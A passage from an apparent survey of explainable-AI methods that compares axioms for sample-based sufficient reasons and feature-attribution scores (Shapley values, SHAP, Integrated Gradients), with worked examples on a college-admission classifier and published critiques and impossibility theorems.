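| Instance | f₁ | f₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

1. Feasibility, Success and Coherence together imply Sample Validity, by the same argument that makes reasons sufficient on the full space. The function must therefore return weak abductive explanations.
2. For x₁, these are {f₂ = 1} and the whole instance. The literal f₁ = 0 alone is not enough, because x₃ shares it. Sample Irreducibility excludes the whole instance, so {f₂ = 1} remains.
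3. For x₂, the same reasoning leaves only {f₁ = 1}.
4. An instance with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 1 fits both explanations, which violates Coherence.

This example has three classes, but the conflict also occurs with two. It arises with four people: our applicant, Ann, an admitted repeat applicant (E = 1, F = 0, W = 0, G = 0) and a denied repeat applicant (E = 0, F = 0, W = 0, G = 0). Ann differs from our applicant only in work experience, which forces {W = 1} as our applicant's explanation. The two repeat applicants differ only in the exam, which forces {E = 0} for the one who failed it. These two reasons also conflicted in the sample with Dan, but here the function must give both.

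### Leaving some people without an explanation

One option is to give up Success. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, had already proved that minimal sample-based reasons cannot satisfy both Success and Coherence. They treat each reason as an argument for its class, and say that two arguments attack each other if they support different classes but could fit the same instance. Their functions select some of the largest possible sets of arguments without attacks, for example those that explain the most instances, and keep only the arguments that all the selected sets share. This guarantees Coherence. In the sample with Dan, however, no argument is in all the selected sets under any of their selection rules, so neither person gets an explanation.

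Experiments on five datasets, each small enough to list the whole input space, measured how common such conflicts are. With an eighth of the space as the sample, almost every minimal reason was attacked. With half the space, 0.04% to 3.5% of the reasons were unattacked, depending on the dataset, and even with 94% of it, only 39% to 67% were. A function that returns only unattacked reasons explained no instances. Selecting the sets with the most arguments explained 40% to 60% of instances, and selecting the sets that covered the most instances explained 14% to 96%.

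The share of unattacked reasons can differ from the share of correct ones, although Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier interpret the first as the second. For example, {W = 1} is unattacked but incorrect in the sample with Ann, and {E = 0} is attacked but correct in the sample with Dan. Amgoud et al. also caution that real cases may occupy only a small part of the input space, in which case many of the conflicts would involve people who do not exist.

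### Irrefutable explanations

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prefer to keep Success and Coherence and accept longer explanations. They argue for Success because legislators have recognised a right to an explanation, and for Coherence because explanations should not be erroneous. They describe all the functions that satisfy these two axioms and Feasibility. Each function picks an envelope, a set of weak abductive explanations that contains no conflicts and at least one explanation for every sampled instance. It returns the members of the envelope that fit the instance being explained. The sample itself is an envelope, and choosing it gives the trivial function that explains every decision by repeating the whole input.

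The irrefutable explainer uses a better envelope, which keeps every weak abductive explanation that conflicts with no weak abductive explanation for another class. To test a candidate, an algorithm goes through the sampled instances of other classes. From each one it removes the literals that contradict the candidate, then checks whether the remaining literals still fit only sampled instances of that instance's class. If they do, they are a conflicting explanation and the candidate fails. To find a short explanation, the algorithm starts with the whole instance and drops literals as long as the rest stays irrefutable. Both the test and the search take polynomial time.

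When Dan is the only other person, the applicant's shortest irrefutable explanation is {E = 1, W = 1}, which happens to be the true reason. Dan's is {E = 0, W = 0}, although {E = 0} alone would have been enough. The function drops {E = 0} because it conflicts with the false reason {W = 1}.

A larger sample can produce a worse explanation. If we add Ann and Ben, nobody admitted in the sample has applied before, so {F = 0} looks like a reason for Ben's denial. This false reason means that the true one, {E = 1, W = 1}, is no longer irrefutable. The applicant's only irrefutable explanation is now their complete application, and the function violates both Monotonicity and Counter-Monotonicity.

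Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui illustrate the problem of length with a dataset of 101 zoo animals, which have 16 features and belong to seven classes. They assume a classifier that classifies all 101 correctly. The minimal sample-based reasons are short: the antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow is a bird because it has feathers. But a feathered animal that gives milk would fit both reasons, so the reasons violate Coherence even though the dataset has no such animal. The irrefutable explanation they found for the antelope has 14 literals, including that it has four legs and a tail and isn't venomous, and none of them can be dropped.

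### Surrogate classifiers

The other solution is to replace the classifier with a simpler surrogate that gives the same answers on the sample. The explanation function then returns reasons that are sufficient for the surrogate on the full input space. Reasons that are sufficient for the same classifier cannot conflict, so Coherence holds. A suitable surrogate always exists, because a decision tree with enough branches can reproduce the labels of any sample. Standard algorithms build such a tree in polynomial time, and finding sufficient reasons for it is also fast.

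For the zoo animals, the classic tree-building algorithm ID3 puts milk at the root of the tree. The antelope's explanation shrinks from 14 literals to one, "gives milk", and the crow's becomes "gives no milk and has feathers", so the two can no longer conflict.

The short explanations come from an arbitrary choice of tree. A tree that tested for feathers first could fit the 101 animals equally well. It would explain the crow's classification by its feathers alone, and the antelope's explanation would have to include its lack of feathers. The two trees classify feathered animals that give milk differently, and the data don't show which tree matches the classifier. In the admission example, a tree that tests only E and a tree that tests only W both classify our applicant and Dan correctly. The first gives {E = 1} as the reason for admission and the second gives {W = 1}, but neither reason holds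 for the real classifier. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui acknowledge that the choice is essentially arbitrary and that the reasons may not hold for the original classifier.

They also prove that for every envelope there is a surrogate that agrees with the classifier on the sample and for which every explanation in the envelope is sufficient on the full space. This applies to irrefutable explanations too. Success, Coherence and Feasibility together therefore guarantee that the explanations are all true of some function that matches the classifier on the sample, though that function may differ from the classifier on unchecked inputs. Neither the irrefutable nor the surrogate explainer is certain to recover all the reasons that hold on the full space. The researchers leave open the problem of finding a fast, coherent method that recovers as many as possible.

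Some recent methods make similar compromises. *ReasonX* also takes its rules from a surrogate decision tree, but it returns no rule when the tree is not confident enough about the instance, so it does not satisfy Success. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) describes an algorithm that groups the cases seen so far into non-overlapping boxes, each with one label. If a new case falls into a box with the wrong label, the algorithm splits the box into its individual cases. The boxes therefore never contradict each other, but an explanation given earlier may later be withdrawn.

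## Axioms for numerical scores on input features

The sufficient reason {E = 1, W = 1} guarantees our applicant's admission, but it doesn't show whether the exam or the work experience contributed more. Attributions give each feature a numerical score for its contribution. Their axioms come mostly from economics, where the original problem was to divide a joint payoff or cost among several people.

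### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should share what they earn together. He described the group by a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that each subset S of the members could earn without the others. To explain a model, one treats the features as members and lets v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known. Four axioms restrict the scores:

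- Sum rule: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features.
- Symmetry: if adding feature i or feature j to a set that contains neither always has the same effect on v, then i and j get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Shapley proved that exactly one formula satisfies all four. With n features, the score of feature i is

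φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. Suppose someone reveals the features one at a time in random order. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change in the output at the moment when i is revealed.

The uniqueness proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, starts with simple value functions. For a set T of features, let u_T(S) be 1 if S contains all of T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T must get zero by the dummy axiom, so by symmetry and the sum rule each feature in T must get 1/|T|. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these functions in exactly one way, so linearity determines its scores too.

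### Scores for the admitted applicant

To use the formula, we have to decide what a model outputs when some features are unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) averages the output over all values of the unknown features, treating every combination as equally likely. For the admission classifier, v(∅) = 7/16, because 7 of the 16 possible applicants get in. The table shows how knowing the applicant's work experience changes the average, depending on which other features are already known.

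| Known features | Average before | Average after learning W = 1 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/16 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| E | 7/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| F | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| G | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| E, F | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| E, G | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| F, G | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| E, F, G | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives W a score of 45/192, or about 0.23. The same calculation gives 85/192 (about 0.44) for E and −11/192 (about −0.06) for each of F and G. The four scores add up to 9/16, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the base of 7/16.

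According to these scores, the exam contributed almost twice as much as the work experience, while first-time status and low grades counted slightly against the applicant. The sufficient reason {E = 1, W = 1} omits F and G. The two explanations don't contradict each other, because the sufficient reason lists features that were enough to settle the decision, while the scores measure how far each feature moved the average outcome, over all orders in which someone could have learned the features. F and G have no effect once W = 1 is known, so their negative scores come entirely from orders in which they are revealed before W.

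### One formula, many value functions

Shapley's axioms restrict the scores for a given v, but they do not determine v. Lundberg and Lee's method SHAP uses the conditional expectation

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the model's average output over inputs that share the instance's values for the features in S. Lundberg and Lee justify the scores with three axioms. Two are the sum rule and "missingness", by which features marked as absent get zero. The third is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every set rises or stays the same, its score must not fall.

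They also connect Shapley values to LIME's linear regression. If the regression covers every set of features and gives a set of k features the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size, its coefficients are the Shapley values. With four features, sets of one or three get a weight of 1/4 and pairs get 1/8. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which enforces the sum rule. LIME's own weights are heuristic and generally give other scores.

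*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the freedom to choose v makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. Besides conditional expectations, it studies Baseline Shapley, in which unknown features take their values from a fixed baseline input. The next table applies the same formula to our applicant with four value functions. Dan and Ann have no work experience. Dan failed the exam and Ann passed, and both otherwise match the applicant.

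| Unknown features take | E | F | W | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values, averaged uniformly | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| The value 0 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dan's values | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ann's values | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows satisfy Shapley's axioms. With Ann as the baseline, the exam gets no credit, because the scores explain why the college admitted the applicant and not Ann. Sundararajan and Najmi think it is useful to be able to choose the baseline. For example, a rejected loan applicant could choose a baseline that matches their own age, so that the explanation only includes things they can change.

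Conditional expectations cause a different problem, because they can give a nonzero score to an input that the model ignores. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model outputs y² and ignores its other input, x. Nearly all the data are split evenly between (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the instance to explain is a rare input, (5, 5). The average output is close to 2.5 and the output for this instance is 25. In these data, x = 5 implies y = 5, so x gets half of the difference, about 11.25. The dummy axiom still holds for v, because x changes the value of v, but it fails for the model.

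The same effect occurs in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of ten features, but the method based on conditional expectations also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. If no two patients in the data share a value for any feature, any one value identifies the patient, and all ten features get the same score. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a protected feature.

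Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that baselines also have a drawback: they create mixtures of two inputs that may be unlike any real case, such as a photograph with some pixels replaced by black ones. Sufficient reasons involve the same choice, since the guarantee can cover all combinations of values or only possible ones. The problem disappears when features are independent, because conditional expectations then give the same scores as averaging over random baselines, which is why we can use the uniform average in our example.

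Sundararajan and Najmi also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which leaves out the symmetry axiom on the grounds that it is redundant. Suppose a model multiplies three features that are all 1 for the instance but almost always 0 in the data. A rule that always reveals the features in the same order, and scores each by the change it causes, satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's axioms. It gives nearly all the credit to the last feature, whereas the Shapley value gives each about a third. Restoring symmetry as an axiom fixes the theorem, but Sarpong and Commey repeat the version without it.

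### Integrated Gradients

Shapley's axioms concern sets of features that are either known or unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted axioms for neural networks, whose inputs vary continuously, and began with two:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

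Gradient maps violate Sensitivity. For example, suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the output is higher than at the baseline x = 0. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this by using a baseline. In effect, they replace the slope at the input with the change in output over one large step from the baseline, which can be nonzero even when the slope is zero. But Sundararajan and colleagues show that the resulting scores can depend on how the network is built.

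Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes on the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Integrated Gradients satisfies the sum rule, because adding up all the slopes along the line from x′ to x recovers the total change f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues say that the sum rule implies Sensitivity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this holds only for methods that give zero to features with the same value in the input and the baseline. Integrated Gradients does this, but another method could satisfy the sum rule by crediting a feature that had not changed.

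To apply the formula to the admission classifier, one needs a smooth function. The polynomial

f = E · (1 − F(1 − W)(1 − G))

agrees with the classifier on all 16 applicants. Take 0 as the baseline for every feature. On the straight line to our applicant, E, F and W all equal α while G stays at 0. The slopes for E, F and W are then 1 − α + α², α² − α and α², and their integrals are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. These are exactly the Baseline Shapley scores for the value 0, because the two methods agree on every polynomial that contains no powers of a feature above the first.

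If F² replaces F in the polynomial, the function still classifies all 16 applicants correctly, but the scores for E, F and W change to 11/12, −1/6 and 1/4. The two polynomials differ between 0 and 1, so this does not violate implementation invariance. However, it means the scores for yes/no features depend on the model's output at values no applicant can have, such as 0.5 for having a job.

For other functions, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the minimum of two features, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2 because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. The researchers call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

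Integrated Gradients satisfies an axiom called proportionality, but Baseline Shapley does not. The axiom requires scores to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi report scores of 180 and 36 for Integrated Gradients, a ratio of 5 to 1, and 170 and 46 for Baseline Shapley.

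### The dispute over uniqueness

A path method adds up slopes along some path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy the sum rule, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, and that among these methods only the one using a straight line preserves symmetry. They argued that their method, which uses the straight line, is therefore the natural choice.

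Lundstrom and colleagues proved the first claim false if "path methods" means averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Sundararajan and colleagues had borrowed the claim from a theorem about cost sharing, where a larger demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and the theorem does not apply.

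Scores can go wrong when the path doubles back. Let f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The path goes once around the unit square (right, up, left, down), then right and up to the input. Adding up the slopes along it gives −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. These scores satisfy the sum rule, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But no average over paths without reversals could give x₁ a negative score, because f never falls when either feature rises.

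Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. For smooth networks, the methods that satisfy the sum rule, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over paths without reversals. They extend the result to networks with kinks, such as those built from rectified linear units, provided that almost none of each path lies on a kink. The new axiom also closes the same gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients.

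The second step also fails because, as Lundstrom and colleagues note, other single-path methods satisfy all the original axioms. For instance, a curved path could preserve symmetry by having features with larger values start more slowly while features with equal values move together. But changing a feature's units would then change the path and hence the scores, which the axiom of affine scale invariance forbids. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Integrated Gradients is the only path method without reversals that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. The paper also proves that, among attribution methods generally, only Integrated Gradients satisfies linearity, affine scale invariance, the sum rule, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Anyone who rejects proportionality, as a supporter of Baseline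 Shapley would, can reject that conclusion.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the largest score

Marques-Silva and Huang raise a more basic objection to Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason for that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score.

In one example, a classifier has four yes/no features and outputs 1 if and only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees this output whatever x₁ is, and no smaller set of features does. So x₁ is irrelevant and the other three are relevant. The Shapley value of x₁ is 0.172, while x₂, x₃ and x₄ get −0.120 each.

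The admission classifier has the same defect. The only minimal sufficient reason for Ann's denial is {F = 1, W = 0, G = 0}. With uniform averages, F, W and G each get −45/192, or −0.23. The exam, which is not in that reason, gets 51/192, or 0.27.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. For at least one of the 16 inputs, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 61.7% of the functions and has the largest score in 1.9%. Across individual predictions, the rates are about 10% and 0.16%. Irrelevant features with nonzero scores are far more common, and F and G are examples for our admitted applicant.

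The same two researchers had already described four such failures in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), including relevant features that score zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the misranking to functions with any number of yes/no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs, for every even number of features from four up, a function and an input for which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score.

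One possible reply is that the positive score resolves the problem, because it shows that Ann's exam result counted towards admission. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this for their own example, arguing that x₁ neither helps to fix the prediction nor could help to change it. Their argument assumes that importance means belonging to a minimal sufficient reason. The score of 0.27 is correct for what the Shapley formula measures, because learning that Ann had passed did raise her average chance of admission before the other features reduced it to zero. It becomes misleading when someone ranks features by absolute score and takes the first one as the main reason for the denial.

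The objection does refute a common justification for Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The dummy axiom guarantees this only for features that never affect v, and Ann's exam result affects v a great deal.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates two other criticisms, that different definitions of the Shapley value exist and that the counterexamples are small and artificial. It replies that the definition it uses is well established, and that the many counterexamples already show the scores misleading people for arbitrarily many classifiers. The counterexamples show that misranking can happen, but not how often it happens in the large models that people use.

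### Changing the value function

Later work by the critics kept Shapley's formula and replaced v. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) sets out their first replacement, which compares labels instead of averaging numerical outputs. Let ζ(x) be 1 if x gets the same label as the instance, and 0 otherwise. The value of a set S is then the average of ζ over inputs that share the instance's values on S. This value doesn't depend on which numbers stand for the labels, which matters when there are three or more classes. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reports that some of the earlier failures no longer appeared in experiments with decision trees that had more than two output values.

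With labels 0 and 1, however, this replacement cannot improve the ranking. ζ equals the classifier's output for an admitted applicant and 1 minus that output for a denied one. The scores therefore either all stay the same or all change sign, so Ann's exam result still ranks highest.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of value function and adopts one that removes all the reported failures. The new function is modelled on voting, where a coalition either wins or loses. Its value v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. If S and feature i together guarantee the prediction, they contain a minimal sufficient reason. When i is irrelevant, this reason doesn't include i, so S alone guarantees the prediction and adding i doesn't change the value. The dummy axiom therefore gives i a score of zero. A relevant feature always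 gets a positive score.

Our applicant now gets 1/2 each for E and W, while Ann gets 1/3 each for F, W and G, and zero for E. The drawback is that v only reflects whether a set of feature values guarantees the prediction. Passing the exam raises an average applicant's chance of admission from 7/16 to 7/8, but v gives that fact alone the same value as no information.

### Scores that aggregate sufficient reasons

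*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to compute scores directly from the list of minimal sufficient reasons, and characterises each by its own set of axioms. Two are indices that political scientists use to measure voting power, and the third comes from work on causal responsibility. The case of Greg, the repeat applicant with work experience and low grades, shows how they differ. His minimal sufficient reasons are {E = 1, F = 0} and {E = 1, W = 1}.

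| Score | Definition | E | F | W | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | Number of reasons that contain the feature | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deegan–Packel | Each reason divides one point equally among its features | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 1 divided by the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley, voting version | Average effect on whether the prediction is guaranteed | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

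Grades score zero in every row, so none of these scores can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The scores differ in how much weight they give to the exam appearing in both reasons. Responsibility gives this no weight, while the voting version of the Shapley value gives the exam four times as much credit as F or W. Such scores are useful when a prediction has too many reasons to list, but they don't show which features belong together, so Greg could not tell from any row that F and W are substitutes.

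### Scores from data alone

All the scores so far require either access to the model or a complete description of it. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, assume only a dataset with its labels. Their axioms include that shifting all the data leaves the scores unchanged, that rotating the data rotates the scores, and that swapping the two labels throughout has no effect. They prove that the axioms characterise a family they call monotone influence measures:

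φ(x) = Σ (y − x) · α(‖y − x‖) · s(x, y).

The sum runs over the other data points y, s is 1 if x and y have the same label and −1 if not, and α is any non-negative function of the distance between them. Each y shifts the scores in its own direction if it has the same label as x, and in the opposite direction otherwise.

If the data consist of our applicant and Dan, then y − x is −1 for E and W and 0 for F and G. Since the labels differ, E and W get equal positive scores. If Ann replaces Dan, only W gets a nonzero score. With all 16 applicants and α = 1, the scores for E, F, W and G are 8, 0, 2 and 0. The family has no rule for what the scores must sum to, so their total has no meaning of its own. The measures never query the classifier, so they also cannot distinguish a feature that the classifier uses from one that only occurs with that feature in the data.

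### Starting from simple models instead of axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the usual axioms too restrictive. They show that the sum rule and the dummy axiom alone determine the scores of any model that uses a single feature. Linearity then fixes the scores of every linear model: each feature gets its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. For smooth non-linear models, the scores equal the corresponding gradient formula plus a remainder. If the scores also change only gradually with the model, the remainder is at most

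L · d · M / 2,

where L limits how fast the scores change, d is the number of features and M measures the model's curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that all such methods resemble the gradient multiplied by the input. For a strongly curved model with many features, though, the bound is loose enough to allow very different scores.

Their alternative keeps only linearity and builds scores upwards from models simple enough to explain with confidence. With two features between 0 and 1, the simplest model outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere. A feature gets a positive score if its value lies within the rectangle's range for that feature, and the score is the length of the rectangle's other side. A long side means that the condition on that feature is easy to satisfy, so most of the credit goes to the other one. Sums of such rectangles can approximate any continuous model. In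 the limit, the scores become

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(x, x₂) dx.

Each feature's score is the model's average output with that feature fixed and the other one free. The equivalent scores for our applicant, with one feature fixed at a time, are 7/8 for E, 3/8 for F, 1/2 for W and 3/8 for G. Subtracting the base of 7/16 from each score gives the change that the Shapley formula uses when that feature is revealed first.

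This construction can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. If the model is f = x₂, for example, x₁ gets a score of 1/2 for every input. Other scores for the rectangles lead to other methods, including several existing ones. The construction therefore requires a choice of how to score the simplest models, much as Shapley's approach requires a choice of value function.

### Which methods satisfy which axioms

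The next table reproduces part of Sarpong and Commey's matrix of methods and axioms. "Partly" means that whether the method satisfies the axiom depends on the model or on the version of the method. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the output.

| Method | Sum rule | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Symmetry | Linearity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
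| Exact Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Occlusion | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LIME | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient map | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

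Some entries in the matrix need correction. It gives exact Shapley values an unconditional "yes" for Dummy and Linearity. Both axioms hold for the value function v, but Sundararajan and Najmi's examples show that they can fail for the model when v is a conditional expectation. TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees, gets the same marks, although one of its two settings uses conditional expectations. Gradient maps do preserve symmetry, because if swapping two features never changes the output, their slopes are equal at any input where the two features have equal values.

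The full matrix also lists Integrated Gradients as continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the input never makes the scores jump. But Lundstrom and colleagues warn that the scores can be very sensitive to the input when a network contains maximum functions. The scores do jump when a model outputs the larger of its two features and the baseline is (0, 0). The first feature gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0 at (1, 0.99), but these scores are reversed at (0.99, 1).

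## Impossibility theorems for feature scores

Integrated Gradients scores can jump when the input barely changes. A better formula cannot always fix such problems, because no formula satisfies certain combinations of requirements. The logical axioms had similar conflicts, but the proofs in this section rely on continuous features or comparisons between models, so they need examples beyond the 16 applicants.

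### The sum rule against locally constant scores

A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and in region i the network computes f(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, with fixed weights wᵢ and constant bᵢ. Within a region, the output changes at a constant rate as a feature varies, so it seems reasonable to keep that feature's score constant too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call this requirement weak dependence. The scores may depend on wᵢ and bᵢ, but not on x's position in the region. Gradient maps satisfy weak dependence because the gradient in region i is wᵢ.

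No method satisfies both weak dependence and the sum rule. If the scores are constant in a region, so is their total. But under the sum rule, the total equals f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, and this difference changes with x wherever the model is not flat.

Integrated Gradients satisfies the sum rule but violates weak dependence. In an example by Srinivas and Fleuret, a model outputs x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). All three inputs lie where x₁ has three times the weight of x₂, yet the ranking reverses because the line from the baseline starts in the other region. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. The scores are also defensible, because at (1.5, 1.5) x₂ did contribute more to the rise from the baseline,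 even though a small change to x₁ would now have more effect.

Their own theorem is broader than the conflict with the sum rule, because it doesn't require the scores to add up to anything. They call scores S(x) complete if some function φ recovers the output from the scores and the input, φ(S(x), x) = f(x), for every model. For a model w · x without a constant, for example, the gradient map is complete, because multiplying each weight by its feature value and summing the products gives the output. The proof compares the number of parameters with the number of scores. With D features, a region's linear function has D + 1 parameters but only D scores, so two different linear functions must share the same scores. Then φ would have to return the same output for both throughout the region, which is impossible because the functions differ.

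The counting argument also requires the scores to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise a single number can store two, for instance by alternating their digits. The number 1324 would then stand for a weight of 12 and a constant of 34, and a decoder could recover both and compute the output. Such a code satisfies both definitions, although nobody would accept it as an explanation. The simpler argument about the sum rule doesn't need this assumption. It also covers the two exceptions that Srinivas and Fleuret list for their theorem, which are networks without constants and models with a single linear piece.

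Their remedy is to give up the format of one score per feature. For a network of rectified linear units with constants b₁, …, b_F in its neurons,

f(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ.

The full gradient consists of the derivatives for the features and the terms for the neurons. It is constant within each region, and the formula recovers the output from it. For example, the model from the last section whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat can be written as a − max(0, b − x) with a = b = 1. At x = 2 the feature's gradient is zero, and the full gradient assigns the whole output to the constant a. This accounts for the output but gives a person little to act on. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret merge all the terms into one heat map, which they acknowledge cannot have both properties either.

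### What someone can infer from the scores

People often use scores to judge what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask when such an inference is reliable. They consider scores that satisfy the sum rule and a narrow form of linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. For such models the two axioms leave no freedom:

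φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

where the average is over the baseline distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP has both properties when it draws the unknown features from the baseline distribution, and that Integrated Gradients has them under mild smoothness conditions.

Suppose two models estimate the chance of admission from an exam mark between 0 and 100. Both give 0.2 at a mark of 0 and 0.5 at a mark of 60. Around 60, the first model's estimate rises with the mark, while the second's falls. With 0 as the baseline, the mark gets a score of 0.3 in both models, so an applicant with a mark of 60 cannot tell from the score whether a higher mark would help.

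The theorem extends this to any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x, such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that it accepts that hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that it rejects the first. Specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1, the sum that tossing a coin achieves.

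1. Take any behaviour g of the model within a distance δ of xⱼ, and any target score s. Build a model that uses only feature j, equals g in that neighbourhood and continues outside it as a straight line with slope β.
2. The score of feature j is g(xⱼ) minus the model's average over the baseline. If the baseline gives some probability to values on the straight part, changing β shifts this average by any amount, so some β produces exactly s.
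3. Do this once for a rising g and once for a falling one, with the same s. All other features score zero in both models. The two lists of scores are identical, so the rule rejects "rising" with the same probability h for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain these constructions. This holds for neural networks of moderate size but fails for linear models, whose scores do reveal the direction of change. Although the class has to be rich, the models in the proof can consist of a few linear pieces, so *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is too quick to dismiss the theorem as unsurprising on the grounds that it concerns highly non-linear functions. *Sum-of-Parts* also has an impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scores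 for whole groups of features avoid it.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what people can learn from feature scores that satisfy completeness (the sum rule) and linearity. Some later papers misdescribe it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report it as showing that the two axioms cannot coexist, although exact Shapley values satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

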